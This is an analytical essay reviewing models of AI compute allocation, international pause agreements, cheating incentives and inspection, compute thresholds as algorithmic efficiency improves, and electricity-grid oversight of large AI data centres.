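Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers doesn't delay stronger models. If customers give up 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and safety research gets more of the compute early on, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower.

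Taking compute from capabilities research also gives researchers more time, but it makes customers wait longer for better models. In Gan's main example, this becomes the less harmful option for customers once capabilities research uses more than 64% of compute. According to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Some of that paid for safety and other internal work, so the share for capabilities research may be closer to 64%.

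All of these results depend on an assumption that favours compute scarcity. Gan's equation for safety knowledge uses safety's share of compute, not the amount, so a general shortage does not hold back safety research in the model. The model is therefore more useful for comparing ways to divide a given stock of chips than for deciding whether the stock should be smaller.

### When only one country slows down

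In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan adds a second country that starts six months behind and keeps going at full speed. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader's discoveries:

follower's progress = own research + 0.106 × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month through diffusion, which at first accounts for 81% of its progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

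Gan inferred the 81% diffusion figure from the AI Futures Project's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, rather than from measurements. In a simpler version of the calculation with constant research speeds, a four-month lag would imply 94% and an eight-month lag 58%. The difference matters because a follower that relied on its own research would catch up much sooner, needing only 4.4 months with no diffusion and as much compute as the leader.

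A follower can also reverse the effect of a domestic safety rule. The table below gives the chance that either country causes a catastrophe. The first column of results shows the chance if the danger ends when one country completes its takeoff, perhaps because its AI can protect everyone. The second shows the chance if the other country continues its own takeoff.

| Leader's policy | Danger ends with the first to finish | Both run to completion |
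|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with research compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capabilities research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Research restricted to older models | 87% | 97% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

Without a follower, the restriction to older models lowers the risk from 75% to 68%, and the ceiling lowers it to 65%. With a follower, both measures raise the global risk above that of a full-speed race, at least if the danger ends with the first country to finish. They slow the leader mainly near the end, which gives a less careful follower time to reach the most dangerous levels too. Gan assumes the follower gains safety knowledge at half the leader's rate.

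If both countries run to completion, the two rules are no longer worse than a race, but only because catastrophe is nearly certain either way. The table is therefore a reason to check what rivals would do while a rule slowed the leader, particularly late in the takeoff, but a poor reason to reject waiting periods in general.

Security can give the leader more time for alignment. Halving diffusion, for example by preventing theft of algorithms, lengthens the leader's longest safe pause from 12 to 15.2 months and lowers the global risk from 29% to 18%. Gan doesn't include the cost of doing this. Security could also conflict with a remedy for racing among domestic companies. Gan finds that these companies would slow to a coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries at once, because none could get ahead, but foreign rivals could read the discoveries too.

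### Why an agreement weakens with time

Two countries that both stop can gain safety knowledge without either falling behind. How much monitoring they would need depends on how dangerous they think it is to rush ahead alone. In an example from Carlsmith, the risk of human extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first and 10% if both go slowly. If its rival holds back, a country gains by rushing only if it values a world under its own control more than 1.8 times as much as one of shared influence (0.9 ÷ 0.5). Otherwise, each country wants to go slowly as long as the other does.

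Gan assumes that cheating is more tempting. In this example, both countries get a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating and 1.0 from racing, while one that secretly advances without an answer gets 3.2. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts and they race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance p of timely discovery is high enough that

1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) ≤ 2.5

which requires p to be at least 32%. That is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

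The required p stays the same throughout the pause, but the time available to discover cheating shrinks. Both countries keep adding chips even while they hold their AI at the same level, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch the leader if it cheated on the first day, 8.6 months if it waited a year, and 5.7 months if it waited two. Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating ever faster, and the cost of monitoring eventually exceeds what either country gains from cooperating. In the main example, this happens after month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause.

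| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months after an alarm | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Countries start equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

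Matched safety research helps by making cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. Cheaper monitoring lets countries afford the faster detection they need. At month 31.8 of the planned pause, a cheater has too little time to catch up before the scheduled restart, so the example no longer applies.

These months are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The AI Futures Project's figures for risk, lag and catch-up are only illustrative. Gan assumed the rate of compute growth, the cost of monitoring, a fixed 12 months for the follower to respond if the leader cheats, and the weight each country gives to survival and control. Gan writes that "No evidence guides" the choice of those weights.

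The example also assumes risks of 10% if both countries cooperate, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. These are much milder than in Gan's own takeoff model, where the risk is 80% with racing and 2.3% with a 36-month joint pause. With the model's risks, cooperation can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the other country cheat than restart, so its threat to restart isn't believable.

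The incentive to cheat would also disappear if both governments thought that advancing alone carried a risk above 34%, instead of the assumed 20%, because the payoff from cheating would then fall below 2.5. Better evidence about alignment could therefore partly replace inspectors, provided it showed that the danger was real and both governments believed it.

In Gan's model, the time for discovery shrinks only because computing power grows, so an agreement that also froze each country's stock of chips would keep that time from shrinking. But enforcing the freeze would require inspectors who could find the chips.

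### Training that needs fewer chips

Under Plan A, an agreement proposed by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would declare their compute, let inspectors count chips, train models only in audited data centres and make research transparent. Compute is promising to monitor because advanced chips come from a few suppliers and large data centres are hard to hide, whereas an algorithm can fit on a memory stick.

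Better algorithms steadily reduce the number of chips that inspectors can safely miss. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a hidden project with a fraction s of the leader's compute can match a halted leader after

ln(1/s) / ln(g) years

Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. A project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates efficiency gains of about sixfold a year, which would shorten these times to 15 and 31 months. The gains might slow during a pause because researchers would have less compute for experiments, or speed up if AI did more of the research.

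Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The table below shows what a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations requires, using the same assumptions about chips and power as for New Carlisle, and how much it would require in later years if the requirement fell sixfold a year.

| Time from now | Operations | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 43,000 | 67 MW |
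| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 7,000 | 11 MW |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 2 MW |

Epoch AI's July count implies a total of 44 million chips, of which 43,000 is about 0.1%. Inspectors who accounted for 99% of the world's AI compute could still miss enough for ten such runs at once. backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute, and argued that sharing algorithms under Plan A would be safe only if every cluster able to use them were monitored.

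In a reply, Vladimir Nesov suggested that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's stronger models, might have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that if so, matching it with newer methods would still take about 10²⁶. If the most dangerous capabilities need larger training runs than most current models do, inspectors have more time, but better algorithms will shrink those runs too.

A fixed legal threshold is also likely to cover more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to handle a large number of models or raise such thresholds over time. But raising them exempts the efficient models that an agreement most needs to cover. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended updating the thresholds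 and adding other measures, which makes more sense than relying on a single number.

### What inspectors can still check

A secret project has to find or steal a good method before its final training run, and finding one can take far more compute than the run itself. It also needs chips to run the finished model, especially if it wants thousands of copies working on the next model. Inspectors may therefore have a better chance of detecting a large research programme than a single training run. Publishing algorithms would weaken this safeguard, because a secret project would no longer have to find or steal a method.

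Auditors can also check how companies use the chips they declare. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job with details such as its purpose, user, model and chip-hours. They think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to cheat. That would be accurate enough to enforce a broad limit on research compute, but a company could still hide a training run, since 6% of the chips at New Carlisle is about 42,000.

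The audits would have to reach well beyond the best-known developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says the total is probably still under half when the AI laboratories at Google and Meta are included. Cloud providers and other owners hold much of the rest.

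Carlsmith expects that a large coalition could prevent dangerous development for at least a few years by controlling compute and tightening the limits as algorithms improve. He is much less confident that this would work for decades. Monitoring algorithmic research closely enough to make it last that long might require frightening levels of surveillance. Approving new models internationally would also be difficult, because assessors would need to see a country's most valuable methods and might pass them to its rivals. An agreement that let development resume safely could therefore spread those methods faster, which would leave less time to catch a cheat.

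### Using the electricity supply

Governments could also use the electricity supply to monitor and control large AI sites. A company that wants hundreds of megawatts usually has to tell a grid operator years in advance. The operator could require the company to say whether the site will train advanced models, who will use the chips and how to shut the chips down in an emergency. A safety agency would then have to check the answers, since grid engineers can't judge the risk of an AI model.

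Governments already attach comparable conditions to electricity. Hydro-Québec has a separate rate for cryptocurrency mining above 50 kilowatts and can charge customers who gave a different use when they applied. Ireland requires new data centres to provide new generating capacity. The EU requires data centres with more than 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year, but not to describe the work they do. Such rules are practical for ordinary purposes, but they don't show whether officials can identify dangerous AI work.

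The method would work best for planned sites of hundreds of megawatts, where a government can refuse or delay a connection before the chips arrive. It would be much weaker against a hidden training run. A run drawing today's 67 megawatts might attract attention, but one drawing 11 megawatts could be mistaken for a factory or an ordinary data centre. A threshold of 500 kilowatts would cover even the two-megawatt run in the table, but it would also cover many harmless sites. The meter would record only how much power each site used, not what its chips were doing.

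Officials may also find it hard to stop an AI in an emergency by cutting the power. A data centre may have its own generators, or run hospital and banking systems alongside the AI. Copies of the model may be running elsewhere. Agreements that require data centres to use less power when the grid is short could help, because operators would have to work out in advance which jobs can stop safely.

Strict conditions on grid connections would give developers another reason to build their own gas-fired power stations. Oversight would therefore have to cover private power stations too, or the companies with the largest projects could avoid it by leaving the grid.
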